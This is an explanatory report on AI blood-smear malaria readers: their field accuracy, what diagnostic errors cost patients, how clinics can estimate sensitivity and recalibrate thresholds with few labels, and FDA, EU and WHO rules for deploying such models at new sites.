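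*Remoscope* (Lebel, Jeyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a $2,000 prototype that photographs fresh, unstained blood as it flows through a very thin chamber. It can examine up to 2 million red cells in 12 minutes, at about $1 per test. In 601 clinic visits in Uganda, its sensitivity against PCR was 83% and its specificity was 96%. These figures exclude runs the team discarded for faults such as air bubbles, poor focus and stuck cells. Fixed hardware prevents some variation between sites but can introduce faults like these.

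### The 2026 meta-analysis

Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, combined ten studies, including those of EasyScan GO, Malaria Screener and iMAGING, and the first trials of miLab. Some studies used more than one reference test, so they count in both lower rows. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Reference test | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
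|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy or PCR (all studies) | 10 | 89.2% (83.7–93.1) | 89.7% (81.2–94.6) |
| Microscopy | 9 | 87.7% (78.2–93.4) | 91.4% (77.3–97.1) |
| PCR | 4 | 90.7% (83.7–94.9) | 88.3% (76.2–94.6) |

The abstract gives the microscopy figures as the overall result, so papers that cite the meta-analysis may quote either pair. The intervals describe the average across studies, and a single clinic's results can fall well outside them. Specificity was 66.7% in Sudan and 51.5% at Das's poorer sites.

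Faratisha and colleagues describe the combined sample as 6,754 patients, but 55 of these are the WHO's examination slides, and Das's 2,250 slides include some from follow-up visits. The studies also used different units of analysis, such as slides, fields of view and image patches.

Faratisha and colleagues write that only seven of the ten studies they reviewed reported external validation, but their table marks eight. The table lists the EasyScan GO trial as "unclear", even though the system's developers had trained it on no images from the test sites. Faratisha and colleagues also rated three studies at high risk of bias in patient selection. They note that poor staining and debris led to false positives, and that low parasite counts reduced sensitivity.

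They conclude that automated readers match "advanced" microscopists, the second of the WHO's four levels. This is true for sensitivity but not for false positives. The research criteria that Das and colleagues used allow a false-positive rate of at most 5% at that level and put any reader above 10% in the lowest level. The pooled rate was 10.3%, so the average device would be in the lowest level on that measure.

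### One thousand patients with fever

Malaria was far more common among people in these trials than it is in many clinics, so a positive result is less reliable in those clinics. In the EasyScan GO trial, 43% of slides were positive, partly because each site had to supply at least 80 positive and 80 negative slides.

Suppose 1,000 patients with fever come to a clinic and 2% of them, or 20, have malaria. At the pooled sensitivity of 89.2%, an automated reader detects about 18 of the 20 infections. At the pooled specificity of 89.7%, it also wrongly identifies about 101 of the 980 uninfected patients as infected, so only 15% of its 119 positive results are correct. The table compares this with a clinic where 40% have malaria, and with the accuracy measured in two of the trials.

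| Accuracy and share infected | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures, 2% infected | 18 | 2 | 101 | 15% |
| Pooled figures, 40% infected | 357 | 43 | 62 | 85% |
| EasyScan GO at poorer sites, 2% infected | 19 | 1 | 475 | 4% |
| miLab in Ghana, 2024–25, 2% infected | 19 | 1 | 10 | 65% |

At 2% prevalence, only about 1 in 400 negative results is wrong, so the clinic could have a microscopist check only the smears that the reader flags as positive. The microscopist would then check 119 patients instead of 1,000. If this review worked as well as it did in Sudan, the 101 false alarms would fall to about 12, and about 60% of the remaining positive results would be correct.

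### What errors cost patients

Missing *P. falciparum* is the most dangerous error, because the infection can become severe and kill a patient who goes home untreated. Most of the infections that automated readers miss are light, but a light infection may be an early one that is still growing.

Naming the wrong species can lead to the wrong drug. In Ethiopia, miLab misidentified the species in 15 of the 195 single-species infections it detected above 20 parasites per microlitre. Health-centre microscopists did so more often, in 25 of 178 infections. Six of miLab's errors were *P. falciparum* infections that it called *P. vivax*. Ethiopian guidelines recommend chloroquine for *P. vivax* and artemether-lumefantrine for *P. falciparum*. Ewnetu and colleagues consider naming the wrong species less serious than missing an infection, since either treatment often clears either species, but drug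 resistance makes failure more likely. Mistaking *P. vivax* for *P. falciparum* also matters, because *P. vivax* can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse unless the patient takes an additional drug.

Undercounting parasites can hide how ill a patient is. The WHO treats *P. falciparum* in more than 10% of red cells as one sign of severe malaria. In Ghana, miLab's counts were on average 47% below those of expert microscopists. With an error of that size, a patient with 12% of red cells infected would appear to have about 6%.

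A false positive exposes someone to the side effects and cost of drugs they don't need. Malaria shares symptoms with many other diseases, and a false positive can also lead clinicians to stop looking for the real cause of the fever, which may be another infection that needs treatment.

Clinics with the oldest equipment may have the most errors, but this is an inference, because none of the trials compared clinics by the age of their equipment. Das's poorer slides came from trained research groups using a common protocol, and routine clinics may well produce worse ones. EasyScan GO has its own lens and camera, but a phone app also depends on the clinic's microscope, and Sultani's experiment showed how much a cheap microscope alone can reduce accuracy. These clinics are also the least likely to have an expert to review positive results or a PCR machine to detect missed infections.

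Such clinics may still benefit if their present testing is weak. At the Ethiopian health centre, miLab detected 96% of the *P. falciparum* infections above 20 parasites per microlitre, while local microscopists detected 78%. However, miLab's specificity was 86.0%, compared with 99.4% for the microscopists. If 40% of 1,000 patients were infected, switching to miLab would detect about 70 more infections and add about 80 false alarms. If 2% were infected, it would detect about 4 more infections and add about 130 false alarms.

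## How can a clinic measure a model's accuracy with few labels?

The most reliable method is to run the model on a random sample of the clinic's own patients and compare its results with an expert's. Few of those patients will be infected, so a good estimate of sensitivity can require a sample of more than a thousand. The clinic can also use unlabelled images to detect that something has changed and to help correct the decision threshold, but it can't use them to estimate how many infections the model misses without making assumptions that it needs labels to check.

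### How many infected patients a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a model's sensitivity is above 95%, a clinic needs to test it on at least 59 infected patients, and the model must find all of them. A model with a sensitivity of only 95% would find all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. If 5% of patients have malaria, the clinic will need about 1,200 patients on average to get 59 infections, and nearly 1,400 to have a 90% chance of getting that many.

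Few models would pass. One with a true sensitivity of 98% would miss at least one of the 59 infections about 70% of the time, and one that finds nine in ten, like most automated malaria readers in trials, would almost always fail. For such a model it makes more sense to estimate sensitivity than to set a pass mark. To estimate a sensitivity near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of infected patients needed is

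n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, n is about 138 infected patients, so a clinic with 5% prevalence would need to test about 2,800 patients. The table shows the uncertainty in smaller tests when the model finds exactly 90% of the infections.

| Infected patients tested | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Patients needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55–99.7% | 200 |
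| 20 | 18 | 68–99% | 400 |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–94% | 4,000 |

Specificity is much cheaper to measure, because most patients are uninfected.

These calculations assume independent cases, so a clinic should count patients rather than cells. If each of 10 patients supplies 100 cells, and results for cells from the same patient have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 cells provide only as much information as about 168 independent cells (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05)).

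### Enriched and stratified samples

A clinic can use enriched sampling, which means testing the model on stored slides with known results, say 60 positive and 60 negative, instead of screening thousands of patients. The share of positive calls that are correct will be far too high in this sample, but the clinic can use Bayes' rule to recalculate it for its real prevalence.

Stored positives are infections that somebody found, so light ones are probably underrepresented, and this bias is harder to remove. Suppose sensitivity is 57% below 200 parasites per microlitre, as in the EasyScan GO trial, and 90% above that level. If 30% of a clinic's infections are below it, the model's actual sensitivity there would be 80%, but a test on stored positives would give 88% if only 5% of them were that light.

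Stratified sampling starts from ordinary patients and uses the model's own results to decide which to label. Suppose a model reads smears from 2,000 patients, and an expert checks a random part of each group:

| Model's result | Patients | Checked by the expert | Infected among those checked | Estimated infected in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| Negative | 1,800 | 300 | 1 | 6 |

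The estimated sensitivity is 90 / 96, or 94%, and the specificity is also 94%. Without the weights, they would be 98% (45 / 46) and 84%. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that accuracy computed only on the labelled cases is usually biased unless chance alone decides which labels are missing. The clinic can correct this bias because it chose the proportions itself. It couldn't if technicians had sent the expert only the slides that puzzled them.

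The expert read 400 smears instead of 2,000, but the sensitivity estimate depends on a single missed infection among 300 negatives. The 95% interval for the rate of missed infections runs from almost zero to 1.8%, or up to 33 among the 1,800 negatives. Even if the figure of 90 detected infections were exact, the true sensitivity could be as low as 73%. Checking more of the negatives that scored just below the threshold may help, provided that the missed infections have such scores, but after a change of microscope a model might score infected smears far below it.

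### Resetting the decision threshold

A new camera or stain can make many of a model's diagnoses wrong even if the model still ranks patients in the same order. Suppose that at the original hospital, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for uninfected patients and 3 for infected patients, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model classifies patients as infected if they score above 1.5. The table shows the effect of a new camera that shifts every score by the same amount.

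| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital, threshold 1.5 | 0.983 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| All scores 1.5 higher, threshold 1.5 | 0.983 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| All scores 1.5 lower, threshold 1.5 | 0.983 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| All scores 1.5 higher, threshold 3.0 | 0.983 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The clinic could find the new threshold by scoring 60 smears from patients it knows to be uninfected and using the fifth-highest score as the cut-off. Four of the 60, or 6.7%, would then be false alarms, the same rate as at the original hospital. With so few smears, the true specificity could be from about 84% to 97%. This would not measure sensitivity, because none of these patients are infected. If the new camera also blurred the parasites, infected patients' scores would rise less than uninfected patients' scores, and no threshold would restore both sensitivity and specificity to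 their original levels.

Guillon and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold at each site, because a fixed threshold made their malaria detector miss parasites. The problem also occurs with tissue slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the same slides were scanned on different scanners. The models' probabilities became miscalibrated, although the AUC stayed largely stable.

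A clinic can also keep the old threshold and adjust the model's scores, which requires no labels. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) matches the distribution of scores at the new site to that at a reference site. If the 95th percentile is 0.6 at the new site and was 0.4 at the reference site, the method replaces a score of 0.6 with 0.4.

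They tested this on a breast cancer model whose threshold they had set using one make of X-ray machine. The AUC held up on three other makes, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. In the worst case, a scanner in Hungary, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough to make the correction.

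The index barely changed on the other two machines, from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, although the correction largely restored the balance. The same happened at two unseen Camelyon17 hospitals. A sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 70% gives the same index as 82.5% for both, so an index like this can stay the same despite a change that matters a great deal to patients.

The matching assumes that the share of positive cases is about the same at both sites. That was true of Roschewitz and colleagues' data, where 1.8–2.5% of breast images and half of the tissue patches were positive. Malaria prevalence varies much more. If 20% of patients at the reference site were infected, and the model's sensitivity and specificity there were both 93%, it would call about 24% of patients positive. After matching, it would also call about 24% positive at a clinic where only 2% had malaria.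 That clinic would do better to use its 60 uninfected smears than to use matching.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Several methods try to estimate accuracy itself without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compare the main ones:

- Average confidence takes the mean of the model's confidence in its predictions as the estimate. Difference of confidence starts from the accuracy at the original site and subtracts the fall in average confidence.
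- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that the right share of images exceeds at the original site. If accuracy there was 80%, it picks the level that 80% of the images exceed. The share above that level at the new site is the estimate.
- Model agreement trains a second network with another random seed and counts how often the two give the same answer.

The methods can disagree widely about the same images. Take ten cells from each site with these confidences:

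| | Confidence in each of ten predictions |
|---|---|
| Original site (8 of 10 correct) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| New site | 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55 |

Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 76% at the new site. Average confidence fell by 10.5 points between the sites, so difference of confidence subtracts 10.5 from the original accuracy of 80% and gives about 70%. ATC gives 50%, because only five of the ten new cells are above 0.75, compared with eight of the original cells.

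Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because unlabelled images show which images occur but not what their correct labels are. Suppose that at the original site half of all cells are dark, 90% of dark cells are infected and 10% of pale ones are. A classifier calls every dark cell infected. At a new clinic only 20% of cells are dark. There are at least two explanations:

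| Possible reason for fewer dark cells | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive calls that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stain or the cells differ, but a dark cell is as likely to be infected as before | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Infection is rarer, but infected cells look the same as before | 90% | 90% | 56% |

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no program could tell from them which sensitivity is right.

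The estimates are often good for overall accuracy. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, tested them on 30 networks for Camelyon17 and 30 for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes whose test images come from a different site. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points.

| Method | Camelyon17 | PathMNIST |
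|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidence | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| ATC | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| ATC with a check for unfamiliar images | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Model agreement | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Model agreement with the same check | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Confidence optimal transport compares the model's predicted probabilities with the class proportions at the original site. It was the most accurate method on Camelyon17, where those proportions are the same at every hospital, and the least accurate on PathMNIST.

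The errors are largest when the new site has types of cases that were missing from training. On a set of everyday photographs, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4 points when the types of animal were the same as in training and 11 points when they were new. For one set of objects, the error reached 18 points. For malaria images, the nearest equivalent is a parasite species that was missing from training.

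Sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each class and combines several estimates. The paper tests MOVAL on two sets of everyday photographs and on skin lesions from seven institutions outside the training data. Its average error in estimating accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value.

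Ten labelled infections would probably give a better estimate than MOVAL. If a model's true sensitivity is 90%, an estimate from ten random infected patients is wrong by 7 percentage points on average, and if it is 50%, by 12 points. The comparison is rough because MOVAL's tasks had between 7 and 100 classes. Li and colleagues themselves recommend a small labelled sample when the shift is severe or the positive class is very rare, as it is in malaria. They also say that MOVAL needs the same labelling rules and similar patients at both sites.

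Developers can look for weaknesses before a model reaches a clinic by testing it on simulated images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes simulating how a chest X-ray might look if it came from another scanner or patient group. Changes in performance on the simulated images correlated with the real changes at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation was better at separating large losses from small ones than at ranking them exactly. The effects of a change in patient group were harder to predict than those of a change in scanner.

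A clinic choosing between several models only needs to know how they rank. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a way to rank chest X-ray models without labels from the new hospital. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether the best model was accurate enough to use.

### Unfamiliar images and referral to a microscopist

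The check that improved the estimates in the last table detects images unlike those in the training set and counts the model's answers on them as wrong. For each new image, it calculates the average distance to the 25 nearest training images in the network's feature space. It marks the image as unfamiliar if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of validation images from the original site.

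On Camelyon17, Roschewitz and Glocker found a cluster of test images with almost no counterpart among the validation images, and the network misclassified most of them. But networks sometimes classify unfamiliar images correctly. When a network trained on photographs classified sketches and cartoons, the check rejected so many images that it could make the accuracy estimate far too low. Networks can recognise a new hospital from its images almost perfectly, so a very sensitive check might reject every smear from a clinic where the model works well.

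A program can abstain when it is uncertain and refer the patient to a microscopist, instead of rejecting images. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.796 for one model and 0.743 for another. For a third model, which had degenerate outputs, confidence was no better than chance.

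An AUC of 0.8 leaves many errors undetected. Suppose a malaria model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and its confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If a microscopist checks the 200 patients with the lowest scores, the check covers about 57 of the 100 errors. The other 43 are among the 800 unchecked patients, so their error rate is 5.4%, compared with 10% for all 1,000. For comparison, the miLab machine in Spain marked about 16% of its results for review.

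Conformal prediction chooses the referrals by a formal rule. For each patient, it returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Patients whose set contains both "infected" and "uninfected" go to the microscopist. The guarantee is an average over patients like those used for calibration, so the rate could be 92% for nine-tenths of them and 72% for the rest.

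*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a failure of this kind on Camelyon17. In the test, 90% of the images came from the training hospital and 10% from another. For unreliable images, the standard method's prediction sets contained the correct label too rarely. A clinic that buys a new microscope and keeps using the old one would have a similar mixture of images.

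Any referral rule also depends on calibration, which may not transfer between hospitals. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) fitted classifiers on features from eight pretrained models and corrected their confidence using labels from the training hospital. Across pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, the correction worsened calibration at the second hospital 16% of the time. When the second dataset also defined a positive case differently, the figure was 61%.

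### Monitoring after a new batch of stain or a new camera

A model's accuracy may change within months, and the simplest warning sign is a change in the share of patients it classifies as positive. Suppose that share is normally 10%, and a new batch of stain produces more debris and raises it to 24%. If the clinic investigates whenever the model classifies 10 or more of the first 50 patients as positive, it will catch the problem about 80% of the time. When nothing has changed, the same rule will raise a false alarm 2.5% of the time. An outbreak would also trigger the alarm, so somebody still has to examine the smears to find the cause.

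The share of positive results changes little when a model loses sensitivity. With a prevalence of 5% and a specificity of 95%, a model that finds 90% of infections classifies 9.3% of patients as positive. If its sensitivity fell to 45%, that share would drop only to 7.0%. A clinic would need to test about 1,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and the model would have missed about 33 infections among them instead of 6.

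Photographing the same slides twice is much faster. Before replacing a camera, a clinic can photograph 20 stored smears, some of them infected, with both the old camera and the new one. The patients and the stain are the same, so any consistent difference in score comes from the camera. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 20 smears would have a standard error of about 0.11. That is small enough to make a shift of 0.5 obvious, which in the earlier example lowers specificity from 93% to 84%. For a new batch of stain, the clinic can make two smears from each blood sample and stain one with each batch.

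Roschewitz's team simulated three kinds of change with their breast cancer model: a new scanner gradually replacing the old one, a new scanner added alongside the old one, and a software update that sharpened the images. In each case, the uncorrected model's balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. Matching the scores continuously kept the balance close to its target, and it recovered quickly after the software update. The simulations replayed collected images with nearly constant prevalence, so they don't show how well the method would work when prevalence changes, as in a malaria season.

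### Testing or fine-tuning

A clinic with labels for a few dozen infected patients could use them to test a model or to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can help a great deal, as it did for Guillon's detector, but a clinic that uses every label for training can't tell whether the fine-tuning worked.

A small test is usually the better first step, because it can show whether fine-tuning is necessary. Suppose a clinic tests a model on 20 infected patients and decides to fine-tune if it misses five or more. Guillon's detector had a per-image sensitivity of 58.5% at its worst hospital. A model with that sensitivity per patient would miss at least five of the 20 about 96% of the time, while a model with a sensitivity of 90% would do so about 4% of the time. The test can therefore reveal a failure as large as the one at that hospital, although 20 infected patients are too few to show that a model is safe.

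Testing and fine-tuning also need different labels. A test needs only a diagnosis for each patient, but the patients must be chosen at random. To fine-tune a detector, someone has to mark every infected cell, though the clinic can use positive smears it has already stored. A clinic can therefore fine-tune on its old slides and test on new patients, as long as no patient appears in both sets.

Cross-validation lets a clinic use the same labels for fine-tuning and testing. With 60 labelled patients, the clinic fine-tunes a model on 48 and tests it on the other 12. It does this five times, with a different 12 each time, so that each patient is tested once. This measures how well the fine-tuning procedure works at that clinic, but it doesn't test the final model, which is trained on all 60. The result is still uncertain with so few patients.

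Reports of learning from few labels often exclude the labels used for tuning. In a typical low-label experiment, Koyun trained classifiers on 1% of the available training labels but used the whole validation set to correct their confidence. That set supplied 90–96% of all the labels used. For one polyp dataset, the classifier learned from 18 image tiles and the correction used 326, so a clinic with only 18 labelled tiles couldn't have repeated the procedure.

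## What evidence do regulators require before a model is used at a new site?

Regulators require a manufacturer to show that a model works before selling it, but the evidence doesn't have to come from each hospital that buys the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing at hospitals that supplied no training data. The laboratory that installs the model is then responsible for most of the checking, usually under rules that cover laboratory tests in general.

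### How AI devices reach the US market

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. US law exempts some programs that give clinicians recommendations but, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, not those that analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. A program that reads blood smears therefore almost certainly counts as a device.

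By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

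Few of these devices have a registered prospective trial, which tests a device on patients as they arrive rather than on stored images. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 devices cleared up to December 5, 2025. The researchers linked 34 (2.5%) to such trials, and companies led 32 of the 34. Twelve devices had posted trial results, and three had evidence about outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

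The study doesn't show how many devices were tested at more than one site, because its figures count prospective trials. A device tested only on stored images from ten hospitals would be counted as having no prospective trial.

### What the FDA asks about sites and equipment

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain only non-binding recommendations.

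The FDA warns that shortcuts like those Zech's and Howard's teams found in X-rays and tissue slides are hard to detect if the test images have the same flaw as the training images. It therefore says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers should have no access to the test data while building the model. It also wants to know which version of the model was tested, in case the developer adjusted it after seeing the results.

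The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and says that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". Three sites are much better than one, but too few to show that a model works at most hospitals. Manufacturers also don't have to choose the sites at random.

The FDA also asks for several details that matter when a model moves to a new laboratory:

- **Equipment.** The manufacturer should list the compatible input devices and the procedures for acquiring images. It should also explain any calibration that users must repeat, and how they can tell when calibration is needed.
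- **Results for subgroups.** These should include results by clinical site, by equipment such as camera brand, and by the user's skill where relevant.
- **Thresholds.** The manufacturer should explain how it chose them and, if users can change them, who does so and whether the setting applies to a patient, a site or a whole hospital network.
- **Image processing.** Test images should receive only the processing that the device would apply in real use. A manufacturer couldn't justify removing badly stained smears from the test unless its device also rejected them in the clinic.

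The subgroup results may still be too imprecise to reassure a particular laboratory. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it. If only ten infected patients had their samples imaged on one brand of microscope, the estimate of a malaria model's sensitivity with that brand would be very uncertain.

For devices that help clinicians interpret images, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. The results depend on the clinicians as well as the model. In Sudan, for example, trained operators rejected most of miLab's false alarms, so a site without them couldn't expect the same specificity.

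Malaria also makes it harder to follow the FDA's preference for US data. US laboratories diagnose few infections, so a manufacturer would probably need slides from other countries to estimate sensitivity. The FDA warns that foreign patients and medical practice may differ from those in the United States, and asks manufacturers to explain the differences. Conversely, evidence chosen to represent US patients may have little relevance to patients at a clinic in Uganda.

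Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them (MedTech Dive, 2026). A model tested in the right population can still fail with a different microscope, so results for each type of equipment matter too.

### Changing a model after authorisation

US regulators assess a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely the same. Later changes generally need a new submission, which is awkward for developers who may want to retrain their software every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, in what is now called a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022.

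The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. A manufacturer that wanted its malaria reader to work with a second microscope might propose the following:

1. The change adds one named microscope to the list of compatible equipment.
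2. The manufacturer photographs smears from the same patients under both microscopes, retrains the model if necessary and tests it on patients who supplied no training images. It releases the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay within limits set in advance.
3. The main risk is that a less sharp lens will hide small ring-stage parasites, so the test includes enough patients with light infections.

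If the FDA authorised this plan, the manufacturer could add the microscope without another submission. A change outside the plan may still need one, and FDA guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Such a plan covers changes that a manufacturer makes to its product, so it wouldn't cover a hospital that switched stain suppliers without telling the manufacturer. A clinic that fine-tuned the model on 200 of its own images, as Guillon's team did, could rely on the plan only if the manufacturer had included that procedure.

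### Measuring performance after sale

The FDA's draft, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. How they should do this is less settled. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect drift, a change in inputs or performance over time. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* states that the request doesn't express proposed or final regulatory expectations.

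The agency acknowledged in that request that tests on stored data don't predict performance well in changing clinical conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. It asked for advice on performance measures, data sources and the changes that should trigger a response, among other things.

The replies disagreed about who should monitor the models. One commenter wanted monitoring standards for vendors and warned that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves, MedTech Dive reports. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible. Manufacturers argued for existing quality controls, such as complaint handling and feedback review, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

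Complaints are a poor way to detect missed malaria infections. If a reader calls an infected patient negative, the clinic may never learn of the error, especially if the patient goes elsewhere when the fever gets worse. False alarms are less dangerous, and they are easier to notice if a microscopist reviews the positive results. Somebody has to check a sample of negative smears to find missed infections.

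The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, notes that the FDA can already require a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device under Section 522 of the federal device law. Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs more powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Methods for evaluating AI devices in hospitals are still being developed. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, said it had an FDA contract to help develop one. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part. He also advised hospitals to decide before installing a device who has the authority to stop using it. If the device detects malaria, that person would need to know what to do about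 patients it had already classified as negative.

### The European Union

The EU regulates a malaria reader under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. Software that reads chest X-rays comes under the parallel Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer of an in vitro diagnostic must demonstrate its analytical and clinical performance for the intended purpose and keep collecting performance data after sale. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The regulation itself doesn't set a minimum number of test hospitals.

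The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it classes a medical device as high-risk if it relies on AI and needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer's training and test data must be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and reflect the geographical and practical setting of use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

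Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A laboratory controls its own stain and microscope, so it would share responsibility for whether its images suit the model. The Act doesn't specify how many smears the laboratory would have to test.

*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey warns that patients will benefit only if monitoring is properly funded and enforced, because a model's performance at a hospital can decline for months without anyone noticing.

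### Malaria-endemic countries

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends confirming suspected malaria with microscopy or a rapid test before treatment. It also assesses the quality and performance of individual diagnostic products through its prequalification programme, mainly to help UN agencies and governments decide what to buy. National regulators, not WHO, decide whether a manufacturer may sell a product in their country, and their requirements vary.

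Prequalification applies to a product, not to each clinic that uses it. If WHO prequalified an AI microscope after testing it with one stain, a clinic using another stain would still need its own evidence. The WHO slide test for microscopists would be a convenient check, but it can't reveal problems with the clinic's own staining because its slides come from a standard collection. EasyScan GO's results on the test did not predict its false alarms in the field.

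### One malaria reader in a new laboratory

Suppose a regulator has authorised a malaria reader that uses one model of microscope and one supplier's Giemsa stain. A second laboratory wants to use it with a different microscope and another supplier's Giemsa. Who has to retest the reader depends partly on whether the manufacturer's instructions allow the new microscope and stain.

| Place | Manufacturer's responsibility | Laboratory's responsibility |
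|---|---|---|
| United States | To support the new equipment, submit significant changes to the FDA unless an authorised plan covers them | Verify the test before reporting results, or establish its performance if the laboratory has modified it |
| European Union | Update the performance evidence, with a notified body's approval for some changes | Verify the method if accredited, and validate it for use outside the instructions |
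| Countries using WHO prequalification | Report significant changes to WHO and follow national rules | Follow national rules, which vary |

The US laboratory's duty comes from federal rules, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), not from the FDA's guidance on AI. If the manufacturer's instructions allow the new microscope and stain, the laboratory has to show that it can match the stated accuracy and precision. If they don't, the laboratory has changed the test and must establish the test's performance itself, including sensitivity and specificity. The rules don't specify how many infected patients to include, so a laboratory could complete its checks with too few to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity.

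In the EU, the corresponding duty for accredited laboratories comes from the international standard ISO 15189. Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, a laboratory that modifies a reader already on the market in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Connecting an unsupported microscope might count as such a change, depending on the device and its instructions.

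If the instructions say only "Giemsa stain", a laboratory could change supplier and still be following them. The manufacturer wouldn't have altered its device, so the change wouldn't by itself lead to a new FDA submission. The laboratory would still check that the new stain colours cells properly, but a classifier can make errors on a smear that looks good to a microscopist. To detect those errors, the laboratory would need the same paired-smear comparison as for a new batch of stain.
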